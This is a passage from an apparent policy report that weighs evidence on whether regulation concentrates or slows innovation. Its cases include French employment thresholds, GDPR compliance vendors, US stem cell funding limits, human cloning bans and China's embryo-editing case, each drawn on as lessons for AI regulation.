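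Aghion and colleagues calculate that the rules reduce innovation in the French economy by about 5.4 per cent. Four-fifths of the reduction comes from firms innovating less, and the rest from lower entry and from business shifting towards smaller firms. This estimate is less certain than the drop near the threshold, because it comes from fitting a model to the data, and many improvements are never patented.

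The loss was confined to incremental innovation, meaning improvements to existing technology. Another Cato Institute brief explains why. A firm with 49 workers that makes a modest improvement might grow to 52, gain little and have to pay for complying with the rules. A breakthrough might let it grow to 500, when the cost would hardly matter. Besides slowing innovation, the rules changed its direction by pushing firms towards technology that replaces workers, which few supporters of labour law would have wanted.

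### Rules that let newcomers in

Some rules make entry easier, usually because they force an incumbent to share something. For decades AT&T stopped its American customers from connecting other companies' equipment to its telephone network. The Federal Communications Commission struck down the ban in its 1968 Carterfone decision. The Commission later allowed any manufacturer to connect equipment that met published technical standards, and many companies then sold answering machines, fax machines and modems. Manufacturers had to pay for testing, but the cost was small compared with the value of entering a market that had been closed to them.

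Open banking is a more recent example. Since 2018, Britain's largest banks have had to let customers share their account data with other authorised companies. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Tania Babina and colleagues found that investment in financial technology companies increased after governments adopted such policies. Governments were more likely to adopt them where people already trusted these companies, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. GDPR gives people a right to transfer their data, but the British rule also required the banks to build a standard connection that a start-up could use.

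Regulation can also help an unknown company by giving buyers a reason to trust its product. A hospital that can't judge the safety of a new device might otherwise buy only from a manufacturer it knows. Rogers's findings count against this as a general rule, since small firms gained when the FDA relaxed its requirements. But hospitals already understood those devices, so they needed less reassurance. The argument should be stronger for new products, where there is less evidence either way.

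New rules create some demand for compliance services. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy compliance vendors more than doubled by the end of 2018, though from a very low level. Even in this growing market, the concentration index rose from 3,825 to 5,985.

### Which features of a rule predict concentration

Fixed costs hurt firms most when their products are cheap to make. In the German survey, 85 per cent of app developers named administrative burdens as a challenge and 48 per cent named additional costs. Because apps are far cheaper to make than frontier models, these results are a better guide to how a rule would affect small companies that adapt open-weight models than to how it would affect OpenAI's main competitors.

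Uncertainty adds to these costs, and a regulator can often reduce it without weakening the rule. Jia and colleagues note that many large platforms did not announce how they would comply with GDPR until around the day it took effect. Start-ups that relied on those platforms had little time to find out what they had to change. More than a third of the German developers said they lacked knowledge of the law's details. A large firm can hire lawyers to interpret a vague law, and investors and customers may trust its interpretation more than a start-up's.

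Abrupt thresholds keep small firms small instead of driving them out, so the number of firms can rise while the leaders face fewer growing challengers. A gradual rule avoids much of this. If the 2.3 per cent cost in the French example applied only to workers beyond the forty-ninth, hiring the fiftieth would cost €40,920 instead of €86,000, and few firms would have a reason to stop growing. Lawmakers can't phase in every duty this way, since a company either has an independent auditor or doesn't, but they can introduce different duties at different sizes. The revenue thresholds in American AI laws raise the same problem, though far fewer companies are near them.

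The evidence on uneven enforcement is suggestive but not conclusive. Johnson and colleagues report that 21 of 30 European data protection authorities said they lacked adequate staff, money or technology. Among the four largest categories of vendor, the rise in market concentration lasted only in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Firms reacted to the possible size of a fine as well as to how much they dealt with Europe. The maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so websites with few EU visitors risked a large fine for little gain, and they cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors.

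The French regulator issued the first fines for cookie violations in December 2020, two and a half years after enforcement was due to begin. It fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Google earned more than its fine in a day, but a small vendor that misjudged the same vague requirements could have gone out of business. Small vendors therefore had a much stronger reason to comply strictly or leave the market.

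## How limits on stem cell funding changed who did the research

In 2001 the US government placed a condition on public funding for research with human embryonic stem cells. Scientists could avoid the condition by finding other money, whereas a website can't opt out of a privacy law. Several teams have since tried to measure the condition's effects.

Scientists take human embryonic stem cells from embryos a few days old and can keep them growing in a laboratory. The cells can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, which makes them promising for medicine, but taking them has normally destroyed the embryo.

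### The policy of August 2001

James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. A biotechnology company, Geron, helped pay for the work, because since 1995 Congress had barred federal funding for research that created or destroyed embryos. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced it would fund research on cells that others had already extracted. President George W. Bush put the plan on hold when he took office.

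On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced a compromise that let federal money pay for research on existing cell lines but not for making or studying new ones. A line is a stock of cells that all descend from one embryo. The policy did not limit private or state money, and it lasted until President Obama repealed it in March 2009.

The policy allowed less than scientists had hoped, but it was the first to let federal grants for this research go ahead. By 2005 the government was spending about $24 million a year on human embryonic stem cells, out of roughly $550 million for stem cells of all kinds. Scientists who used federal grants for the approved lines and private money for newer ones had to keep two physically and organisationally separate laboratories.

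### Estimating the loss

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells that an NIH report had listed just before the policy. They counted the papers that cited these 16 each year until 2007, as a rough measure of how much research was building on them and where. They used RNA interference, a way of silencing individual genes, as a comparison because American scientists had also pioneered it in 1998 but no similar policy restricted it.

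The method extends difference-in-differences by one step. Suppose American citations to the stem cell papers rise from 100 a year to 150, while foreign ones rise from 100 to 300. The American count grows by a factor of 1.5 and the foreign count by a factor of 3, a ratio of 0.5. Suppose also that in RNA interference, American citations rise from 200 to 500 and foreign ones from 200 to 600, a ratio of 0.83, because other countries are catching up there as well. Dividing 0.5 by 0.83 gives 0.6. So although American citations to the stem cell papers have grown by half, they are 40 per cent below the level expected from the trend in RNA interference.

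Furman and colleagues estimated the shortfall at 35 to 40 per cent, most of it between 2001 and 2003. They repeated the calculation with two other comparison groups.

| Comparison group | 2001 | 2002–03 | 2004–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | −51% | −59% | −29% |
| Neighbouring papers in the same journals | −37% | −46% | −23% |
| Other stem cell research | −28% (not significant) | −36% | +5% (not significant) |

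Furman and colleagues trust the comparison with adult and animal stem cell research least, because many laboratories used several kinds of stem cell and could switch between them. It still looks like the most natural comparison, since the government kept funding that research. If American scientists had switched from embryonic cells to adult ones, the comparison group's output would have risen, making the loss look too big. But the estimated loss is smaller with this group. Perhaps laboratories that worked on both kinds did less of both, or perhaps the comparison with RNA interference exaggerates the damage.

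The timing also casts doubt on the cause. Projects in this field took six months to a year to reach publication, so a policy announced in August 2001 can't explain much of the fall that year. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when nobody knew what Bush would allow, but they accept that they can't fully separate the effect of the uncertainty from that of the policy. Their yearly estimates also show a shortfall of 36 per cent in 1999, before Bush was president, though that figure is only borderline statistically significant.

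### Who could replace federal money

The average loss of output after 2001 was about 33 per cent at the 25 leading American research universities and 46 per cent at all other American institutions. Output at the leading universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely. At the other institutions, it began falling in 2001 and had only partly recovered by 2007.

By the two estimates, research became modestly more concentrated. If the leading universities would otherwise have written 40 of every 100 American papers, they instead wrote 27 and everyone else wrote 32, so the leading universities' share rose from 40 to about 45 per cent.

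Donors seem to explain much of the difference. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its embryonic work separate from federally funded work. A second laboratory is a fixed compliance cost, much like a safety framework or an audit, and a less famous university would have had more trouble paying for it. But withholding federal money did more harm here than the required paperwork.

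American scientists also got around the policy by working with scientists abroad. Papers by purely American teams fell most, while joint papers with foreign scientists fell in 2001 but showed no effect from the policy after that.

### Why another count found no slowdown

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) concluded that the funding limits had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. A search of titles and abstracts found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published between 1999 and 2010. Scientists in the United States had written or co-written 34 per cent of them, compared with 31 per cent of papers on other stem cells and 34 per cent of those on RNA interference.

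A decade's total can hide a short slowdown in a young field. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. If Americans would have written 14 papers in those years without the policy, and the policy halved that number, seven papers would be missing, less than half a per cent of the total. Vakili and colleagues do mention a brief lag in the early 2000s, so the two studies disagree less about those years than their conclusions suggest.

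The two studies disagree more about 2004 to 2007, when Furman and colleagues still find a loss of 29 per cent, partly because they measured different things. Furman and colleagues counted papers that cite Thomson's, which can include review articles and mouse experiments that involve no human embryonic cells. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, counted only original experiments and found a steady American share, 41.2 per cent in 2002 to 2006 and 41.6 per cent in the next five years. They also object to Furman and colleagues' use of RNA interference as a comparison, because it needs neither rare cells nor unusual skills. That makes the comparison less reliable, but it doesn't show whether the estimated loss is too large or too small.

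The American share of papers on embryonic stem cells might have grown without the policy, so a steady share doesn't prove that the policy did no harm. Americans helped to pioneer induced pluripotent stem cells, a later substitute that involves no embryo and that governments hardly regulated. Counting in the same way, Löser and colleagues found that American groups wrote 48.6 per cent of the papers on these cells in 2011, against 40.7 per cent of those on embryonic cells. The gap may be a lasting effect of the policy, or the newer field may have had less time to spread abroad. American work on embryonic cells most likely slowed sharply for about three years, then recovered almost fully by 2007.

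### State money and foreign partners

Both studies found that the policy changed who did the research. Vakili and colleagues found that publications followed similar trends across the American states until about 2007. Publications then rose in the five states that had begun funding the research in 2005 or 2006 and fell in states that never funded it. California ended up with 30 per cent of publications and Massachusetts 12 per cent.

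The recovery began in 2004, but no state awarded research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005, so the first support probably came from private donors and foreign partners. The states then spent heavily, including $250 million in 2007, and by 2010 they were funding most of the country's research on human embryonic stem cells, according to *States now fund majority of human embryonic stem cell research* (2010).

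California was already strong in biology, so it might have led stem cell research even without state funding. Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states* describes a 2015 study by Hillary Alberta and colleagues that accounted for this by comparing stem cell research with other fields. In 2012 and 2013, 42 per cent of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had an author in California, compared with 18 per cent of papers on cancer. More than half of the Californian stem cell papers acknowledged state funding. Connecticut also gained, but Maryland and New York did no better with stem cells than in comparable fields, and only about 3 per cent of the papers acknowledged money from either state.

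How the states spent the money may explain some of this. Connecticut devoted 97 per cent of its grants to human embryonic cells and California 75 per cent, but New York only 21 per cent. Aaron Levine, one of the researchers, wondered in 2010 whether some scientists were describing their existing work as stem cell research to qualify for grants, which would mean that part of the growth was not new research.

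The evidence on foreign partners is mixed. The more convincing finding is from Furman and colleagues, who report that the number of papers Americans wrote with foreign partners held up better than the number of purely American ones. Vakili and colleagues report that American scientists in this field worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in countries that constrained the research, compared with 1.5 times in the comparison fields. They suggest that Americans were hedging against restrictions at home. But permissive countries published about five times as many papers on human embryonic stem cells as constrained countries did, and only about one and a half times as many in the other fields, so Americans who chose partners at random would have produced much the same pattern.

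### The research that the policy targeted

The policy most directly affected derivation, the making of new cell lines. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, sorted 993 papers by subject and found that the American share of derivation research fell from 25 per cent in 1998–2001 to 14 per cent in 2002–05, then recovered to 27 per cent in 2006–08. Over the same periods, the American share of differentiation research, in which scientists turn stem cells into specialised ones such as nerve cells, grew from 25 to 32 and then 33 per cent.

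American research seems to have changed direction more than it slowed. Americans did less of the work the government would not fund and more of the work it would, while China's and Britain's shares of derivation papers each rose by about 17 percentage points. But the evidence that the limits steered research rests on very few papers. American scientists contributed to only five derivation papers in 2002–05, about four fewer than if they had kept their earlier share.

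Moon and Cho also found that 70 per cent of American derivation papers had foreign co-authors, compared with 37 per cent of those on differentiation. They interpret this collaboration as a way around the policy. However, both American derivation papers from before 2002 also had foreign co-authors, so working with foreign researchers may just have been normal in such specialised work.

Moon and Cho doubt that having enough lines already explains why Americans made fewer new ones, since only 21 of the 78 lines that the NIH had approved proved usable and scientists regularly used just four. Some researchers blamed the policy for this reliance on so few lines. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* challenges that explanation, and Löser and colleagues had found that scientists favoured the same few lines whatever their own country's policy. A laboratory has good reason to choose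 cells that others already know well.

### Whether the limits hastened a substitute

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto made ordinary mouse cells behave much like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. It did the same with human cells in 2007. Scientists can make these induced pluripotent stem cells from a patient's skin, without an embryo. If restrictions on embryo research led to the discovery sooner, it would be an example of regulation steering a field towards a less objectionable technology.

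Reviews of the field often attribute the development of induced pluripotent stem cells to the controversy over embryonic stem cells. *Immune cells and RBCs derived from human induced pluripotent stem cells* (2024) describes them as a response to ethical concerns and to limits on research and funding, particularly in the United States. *Application of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells for Disease Modeling* (2021) likewise says the controversy prompted a search for other sources of stem cells. Neither claim shows what motivated Yamanaka. He told the New York Times in 2007 that seeing an embryo under a microscope had reminded him of his daughters and made him want to find another way to do the research. This supports the idea that moral discomfort mattered, but he could have felt it without any law, and American funding rules did not apply to his laboratory in Kyoto.

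The discovery of induced stem cells also has a purely scientific explanation. *Pluripotent stem cell derived hepatocytes* traces Yamanaka's inspiration to nuclear transfer, the technique used to clone Dolly the sheep. Nuclear transfer had shown that an egg can reset the nucleus of an adult cell, so the obvious next step was to find out which genes could do the same without the egg. Thomson's team in Wisconsin also made human induced cells in 2007, using a partly different set of genes. The closeness in timing resembles the simultaneous inventions that Barnett and colleagues collect, and it suggests that the discovery would have come soon with or without the policy.

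Restrictions may have had more influence on how quickly scientists adopted induced pluripotent stem cells. Löser and colleagues found that American groups wrote two-thirds of the papers on human induced cells in 2008. Sweden, Singapore, Israel and South Korea had been prominent in embryonic research under permissive rules, but by 2011 they played only a small part in research on induced cells. Scientists who could use embryos freely perhaps had less reason to switch. The American lead could equally reflect the work of pioneers such as Thomson, which is how Löser and colleagues explain it.

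Research on induced cells also depended on the embryonic cells they were meant to replace. Of 512 papers on human induced cells published between 2007 and 2011, 392 also reported work with human embryonic cells, often just to check that the induced cells behaved as they should. In 2011 it was still unclear whether the remaining differences between the two types mattered, as *Derivation of Two New Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines* noted. A ban on all work with embryonic cells would have removed the standard of comparison and might have delayed the development of induced cells.

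Restrictions on a technology are easier to defend once a substitute exists. In January 2026 the NIH paused the approval of new embryonic stem cell lines for its registry and asked the public about the future need for such cells. Officials cited the success of induced and adult stem cells as a reason to move away from embryonic ones.

### What a funding condition shows about a ban or a licence

The American policy is weak evidence about bans, because scientists who lost federal money could legally continue with other funding. Several other countries legally restricted the research itself. Vakili and colleagues compared ten of these, including Germany, Italy and Japan, with 34 countries that had more flexible rules. The table shows percentage shares of world publications. The rows overlap slightly because some papers had authors in several countries.

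| | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34 | 29 | 34 |
| Countries with legal constraints | 11 | 28 | 25 |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54 | 43 | 37 |

The constrained countries published less than half as much in this field as their strength in the others would predict, while the United States published about as much as expected. The classification is debatable, since Moon and Cho count Japan as permissive. Even without Japan, though, the constrained countries produced only about 7 per cent of publications in this field, compared with 19 and 15 per cent in the other two. *Countries’ Biomedical Publications and Attraction Scores* also reports very low scores in this field for Italy and Germany, which had the strictest rules it examined.

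Comparing fields within the same countries accounts for differences in general scientific strength, but not for attitudes toward embryo research. A country that restricts this research probably also has fewer scientists who want to do it. Legal limits also didn't stop the work completely. Germany allowed research on some imported stem cell lines, and its output grew between 2007 and 2011.

A licensing requirement allows research that a ban would stop, but unlike a funding condition, it applies whoever is paying. Britain has required licences for research on human embryos since the early 1990s. Its scientists still contributed to 8 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 6 per cent in each of the other fields. So a country can require licences and still be strong in the field, at least where the government also funds the research, as Britain's did. It isn't possible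 to tell from one country how much faster the work would have gone without licences.

The American findings on research concentration are also hard to apply to licensing. The leading universities recovered because they could replace federal grants with other funding, which wouldn't make up for the lack of a licence. Well-funded organisations might still find it easier to get a licence, but none of these studies tested that.

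Even the effect of funding conditions depends on the size of the field. Furman and colleagues caution that private money may fill the gap only at certain institutions and in relatively small fields. Harvard's donors gave its institute about twice what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. Few donors could give a university enough to train a frontier AI model.

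## What bans on human cloning did and did not prevent

The American limits on stem cell research only withheld money, whereas dozens of governments outlawed one use of a technique when they banned human cloning. Thirty years after Dolly the sheep became the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists (Lin, 2026, *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*). Campaigners for a halt to AI development often cite cloning for this reason. But the bans deserve credit only if somebody would otherwise have cloned a person, and for most of those 30 years nobody knew how.

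### Nuclear transfer and its two uses

To clone a mammal by nuclear transfer, scientists take an unfertilised egg and remove its nucleus, which holds almost all of its DNA. They then fuse the egg with a body cell from the animal they want to copy, often using a pulse of electricity. If this works, the egg starts to divide as though a sperm had fertilised it. Dolly the sheep, who was born in July 1996 and announced the following February, came from a cell of a sheep that had been dead for several years.

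A cloned human embryo has two possible uses. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer it to a woman's womb so that it could become a child. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists grow the embryo in a dish for five or six days and then remove its stem cells, which destroys the embryo. The cells match the person who supplied the nucleus, so scientists hoped to use them to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would accept.

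The laboratory work is the same for research and reproductive cloning until the embryo is a few days old. A law can therefore ban all human nuclear transfer or ban only placing the embryo in a womb. Opponents of embryo research call the narrower bans "clone-and-kill" laws because they let scientists create cloned embryos but forbid bringing any to birth.

### National laws and the failed treaty

Britain's 1990 law on embryo research defined an embryo by fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the law did not cover cloning. Within three weeks Parliament had made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A human rights issue* (2004). The country's highest court later decided that the 1990 law had covered cloned embryos.

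Many other countries' laws name nuclear transfer, so they might not cover a new method of cloning. Canada avoided this problem by defining a human clone according to where its chromosomes come from, whatever technique produced it.

Some governments passed temporary bans, and these have lasted. Israel passed a five-year ban in 1999 and has extended it until 2028. Russia passed a temporary ban in 2002 and removed its time limit in 2010. Australia, by contrast, banned all human cloning in 2002 but allowed research cloning from 2006, according to The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws*.

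Estimates of how many countries prohibit reproductive cloning vary. Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* put the number at fewer than 30 of the UN's 191 members in June 2004. By 2007 it was more than 50, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. *Stem Cell Statute in Jordan*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, cites a survey that covered 50 countries and left out about 140. All 50 prohibited reproductive cloning, 45 by law and five by guideline.

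*Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) examined 30 countries and found none that expressly permitted reproductive cloning. Seven had no national legislation, though some of these had guidelines or regional laws. Where a country had no rules at all, cloning a child was usually legal, but Pattinson and Caulfield expected governments to act quickly if anyone tried it.

The United States has never passed a federal ban, though both parties have proposed one. According to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, Republicans generally wanted to prohibit all human cloning and Democrats only the reproductive kind. The House passed the broad version in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected the narrow version, 204 to 213. Congress's 1995 limits on federal funding for embryo research do cover cloned embryos.

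State laws fill part of the gap. Around 2015, seven states banned all human cloning, ten banned only reproductive cloning, and more than half had no law on the subject.

In 1998 the FDA also claimed authority over human cloning. It said that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. An approval requirement can work as a ban if the regulator refuses every application.

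A similar disagreement defeated a United Nations treaty. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, describes how France and Germany asked the UN in 2001 for a binding convention against reproductive cloning. Some governments feared that a treaty limited to reproductive cloning would imply approval of research cloning, while others refused to give up research cloning. On 8 March 2005, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, so each government can decide which kinds of cloning that covers. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, considered a binding convention between 2008 and 2011 but dropped the idea.

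Scientific reviews sometimes overstate the strength of these rules. *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer*, for example, states that the United Nations has banned all human cloning and lists the United States among the countries that prohibit reproductive cloning.

### What scientists and companies went on cloning

Few of these laws restricted animal cloning, which became a small business. Companies clone dogs, cats and livestock, and a champion polo team has ridden cloned ponies for years. ViaGen, a Texas company, has charged about $50,000 to clone a dog. In November 2025 it was bought by Colossal Biosciences, which wants to recreate extinct species. Tom Brady, a retired American football player and Colossal investor, said that month that the company had cloned his dead dog.

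Human research cloning had a much worse start. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported cloning human embryos and obtaining stem cells from them, including 11 cell lines made from 185 eggs. By December 2005 investigators had shown that the work was fraudulent. In other laboratories, cloned human embryos stopped dividing after a few days.

In 2013, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon finally made stem cell lines from cloned human embryos, after using more than 15,000 monkey eggs in earlier experiments. The team did not transfer any embryos to a womb. Other laboratories soon repeated the result. By then, scientists could use induced pluripotent stem cells instead, so there was less reason to clone embryos.

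In January 2018, a Chinese team led by Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu announced the first monkeys cloned by nuclear transfer. The two also helped lead the work behind a cloned rhesus monkey announced in 2024. The table compares these experiments with the one that produced Dolly.

| | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Live births | Embryos per birth | Surrogates per birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
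| Dolly | 29 | 13 | 1 | 29 | 13 |
| Monkeys, 2018, from fetal cells | 79 | 21 | 2 | 40 | 10.5 |
| Monkeys, 2018, from adult cells | 181 | 42 | 2, both soon died | 90 | 21 |
| Rhesus monkey, 2024, from fetal cells | 11 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 7 |

These figures leave out earlier failures. Dolly's creators fused 277 eggs to get 29 embryos worth transferring, and the rhesus experiment began with 113 cloned embryos. The rhesus scientists also gave the clones healthier placentas by combining them with cells from ordinary embryos. This technique may be an improvement, but one birth is too few to tell. The worst results are the most relevant to human cloning, because someone who wants a copy of themselves or of a dead child can't supply fetal cells.

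Nuclear transfer has also led to a possible fertility treatment that isn't cloning. In September 2025 Mitalipov's team reported that it had put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and induced the eggs to discard half of their chromosomes, so that sperm could fertilise them. About 9 per cent of the 82 eggs it made this way developed for six days after fertilisation, and those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. If scientists ever make the method safe, a woman without eggs could have a child genetically related to both parents. A ban on all reproductive uses of nuclear transfer could block this treatment.

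### Why nobody has cloned a child

In *Human reproductive cloning* (2020), the Stanford law professor Greely calls the absence of cloned children a real mystery, and finds it especially odd that people stopped announcing plans once cloning looked feasible. Several had promised to clone a human in the years after Dolly the sheep, including the physicist Richard Seed, the fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, and Clonaid, a company founded by the Raëlians, a religious group that believes aliens told it to clone people.

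Clonaid's case suggests that laws were not the main obstacle to cloning a person. At the time, over 150 countries had no law against it. After the FDA stopped its work at a laboratory in West Virginia, Clonaid moved the project to the Bahamas. It announced a cloned baby in December 2002 and claimed 14 by 2004, but it never allowed independent tests, so no birth was confirmed, and few people believed it.

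Oregon is another test, because it had no cloning law when Mitalipov made his embryos there. His team still didn't try to start a pregnancy. The attempt would not have been clearly legal, since the FDA would have refused permission. But nobody is known to have used the published method to attempt a pregnancy in a country without a ban.

The timing partly supports the legal explanation. Between 2004 and 2007 the number of countries with bans rose from fewer than 30 to more than 50, and the announcements faded at about the same time. But Hwang's fraud also came to light in those years, and Zavos failed to produce a baby, so investors had other reasons to lose interest. Even where cloning was legal, they faced the risk that the government would ban it as soon as someone tried it.

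If professional norms were the main restraint on cloning, skilled scientists would refuse to clone a child even where it was legal, and outsiders would make the attempts. This fits the record well. Sixty-three science academies called for a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning but wanted research cloning to continue, as Lorenzi reported in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*. The main international society for stem cell research also opposes transferring a cloned embryo to a womb. A scientist who ignored these views would risk losing grants, colleagues and the chance to publish.

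But the norm rests largely on safety. The US National Academies recommended a legal ban in 2002 but said the government should reconsider it within five years (Congressional Research Service, 2004). The Cambridge biologist Azim Surani said in 2009 that scientists had agreed on the ban because most cloned animal embryos were abnormal (First Things, *Sound and Ethical Fury Against Human Cloning Signifying Nothing*, 2009). So it isn't clear that scientists would keep refusing to clone humans if it became safe.

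Danger and technical difficulty are the best explanation for the lack of cloned children before 2013. If they were the main cause, early attempts should have failed, and attempts should have become more common as the technique improved. Early attempts did fail. Zavos claimed to have tried to clone a child in several women, none of whom became pregnant, according to First Things' *Attempts at Reproductive Cloning Ongoing* (2006). Attempts do not seem to have become more common, since the success with human embryos in 2013 and with monkeys in 2018 brought no new announcements, but the technique had improved only from impossible to extremely dangerous. At the rate for monkeys cloned from fetal cells, a clinic would need about ten women for every birth, and most of their pregnancies would end in a loss. When monkeys were cloned from adult cells, 42 surrogates produced no infant that survived.

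The lack of a cloned child does not prove that nobody tried to produce one. If doctors had secretly transferred cloned embryos to 20 women, with the same success rate as in the monkeys cloned from adult cells, probably no child would have survived.

If weak demand were the main reason for the absence of human cloning, few people would pay for it even where it was legal, and nobody would lobby hard to legalise it. Infertile couples can already use IVF and donated eggs or sperm, which usually give them a child related to at least one parent. No large cloning industry is asking Congress for permission. But Greely doubts that demand has disappeared, and points to grieving parents and to billionaires who openly pursue immortality. A study described on a BMJ blog found that Americans felt mainly anxious and curious about human cloning, which doesn't show how many would pay for it.

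Weak demand can explain why nobody has spent decades making human cloning safe, but not why no child has been cloned, since a single rich customer could fund an attempt. Animal cloning improved because farmers and pet owners paid for it. The danger of human cloning discourages customers, and without customers companies have little reason to reduce the danger. Laws and professional norms strengthen this effect by keeping respectable clinics and investors away, but they have never been tested against a safe procedure that many people wanted.

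### Embryo editing in China

Heritable embryo editing changes an embryo's DNA before pregnancy, so the child is born with the change and can pass it on. In 2018, China's rules on this were much like its rules on reproductive cloning. Ministry guidelines from 2003 prohibited both but set no criminal penalties, and no statute covered either. China also had scientists capable of both, since researchers in Shanghai had just cloned monkeys. Children with edited DNA were born in China that year, so rules of this kind were not enough to prevent embryo editing.

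In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third edited child was born the next year. The fathers had HIV and the mothers did not. He tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps the virus enter cells, so that the children would resist infection. Liu (2020), in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, objects that doctors could prevent transmission of the virus without gene editing, and that the changes might cause harm for generations. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day or so of the announcement.

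A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). One colleague received two years and the other a suspended sentence of 18 months. China had no specific crime of editing an embryo for reproduction, so the court convicted all three of practising medicine without a licence. Liu notes that the maximum sentence for similar conduct was ten years in Britain and 20 in France.

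China, the country with the most advanced primate cloning, had no specific criminal penalty for cloning a child until March 2021, more than 20 years after Dolly. In 2020 it added an article on human genome and embryo research to its Civil Code and created a new crime in its Criminal Law, which took effect the following March. Anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can now go to prison for up to three years in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones.

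The difference between the two technologies is therefore hard to attribute to Chinese law. Editing was much easier than cloning, because He Jiankui could start with ordinary IVF embryos, which often lead to healthy pregnancies, and add one step. Editing also had a plausible medical purpose and more support among scientists. In 2017 the US National Academies suggested that it might one day be acceptable for certain serious diseases, and He may have expected his colleagues to forgive him if the children were healthy. We can't tell from one scientist's decision how much each of these factors mattered, but his case shows that guidelines and professional disapproval can fail to prevent a feasible procedure.

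Laws against heritable genome editing have since become firmer, but some guidelines now leave room to allow it later. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) cites a 2020 survey that found 70 countries with clear policies against heritable editing and none that allowed it. Chinese guidelines issued in July 2024 called any clinical research on it irresponsible at present, but listed the conditions under which the government might consider it. Zou and colleagues read this as a shift towards supporting innovation. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research likewise moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted".

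Other scientists want a firmer commitment. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and two other organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. ISCT's *The likely future of heritable human genome editing* (2025) rejects doing nothing, because of the risks to babies born from edited embryos. By then start-ups had begun to raise money for embryo editing, and some were looking for countries that would allow it. Reproductive cloning has attracted no comparable commercial effort, which is further evidence that demand matters.

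### Whether the bans held, and who kept the research

Human cloning gives limited support to the claim that bans work. Until 2013 nobody could do what the laws prohibited, and since then it has been dangerous and few people have wanted to do it. No government has yet had to enforce a cloning ban against rich companies with a working product and millions of customers. The laws may have prevented some reckless attempts, and the FDA's action against Clonaid shows that enforcement can disrupt one.

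The laws are better evidence that governments can prohibit one use of a technology while allowing related work. Britain banned reproductive cloning but licensed research cloning, and scientists there and elsewhere went on cloning animals. This was possible because the forbidden act, placing a cloned embryo in a womb, is easy to identify. People drafting a ban on superintelligence have struggled to define what it would forbid.

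The broader bans also prohibited useful research. Seventeen of the 30 countries that Pattinson and Caulfield studied, including Germany, France and Canada, did not permit research cloning in 2004. Scientists there could not legally have done what Mitalipov did, although induced stem cells later reduced the loss to research.

There is little evidence that the bans increased concentration. Reproductive cloning has no market for a few companies to dominate. Only a small number of laboratories ended up doing research cloning, but that might have happened under any law, because the work needs rare skills and many human eggs. Funding rules probably contributed. The NIH would not pay for work on stem cells from cloned embryos, which favoured laboratories with private money. California's publicly funded laboratories could not use the Oregon cell lines, because Mitalipov's team had paid women up to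 $5,000 for their eggs and California prohibited such payments.

A ban does not explain China's lead in cloning monkeys. Cloning monkeys was also legal in the United States, and the NIH awarded more than three dozen grants for related research between 1991 and 2004.

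## Whether approval rules slowed or redirected drugs, nuclear power and genetic engineering

The cloning bans never faced strong demand, but medicines, electricity and seed all have eager buyers. In many countries, companies can sell a drug, run a reactor or market an engineered crop only after an authority has approved it. Each of these industries slowed or changed direction under such rules, but other things were changing at the same time.

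### New drugs after 1962

From 1938, companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it in the United States, and the agency had at most 180 days to refuse. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 removed that time limit, gave the FDA control over tests on patients and required companies to prove that a drug worked as they claimed. Congress passed the amendments after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law.

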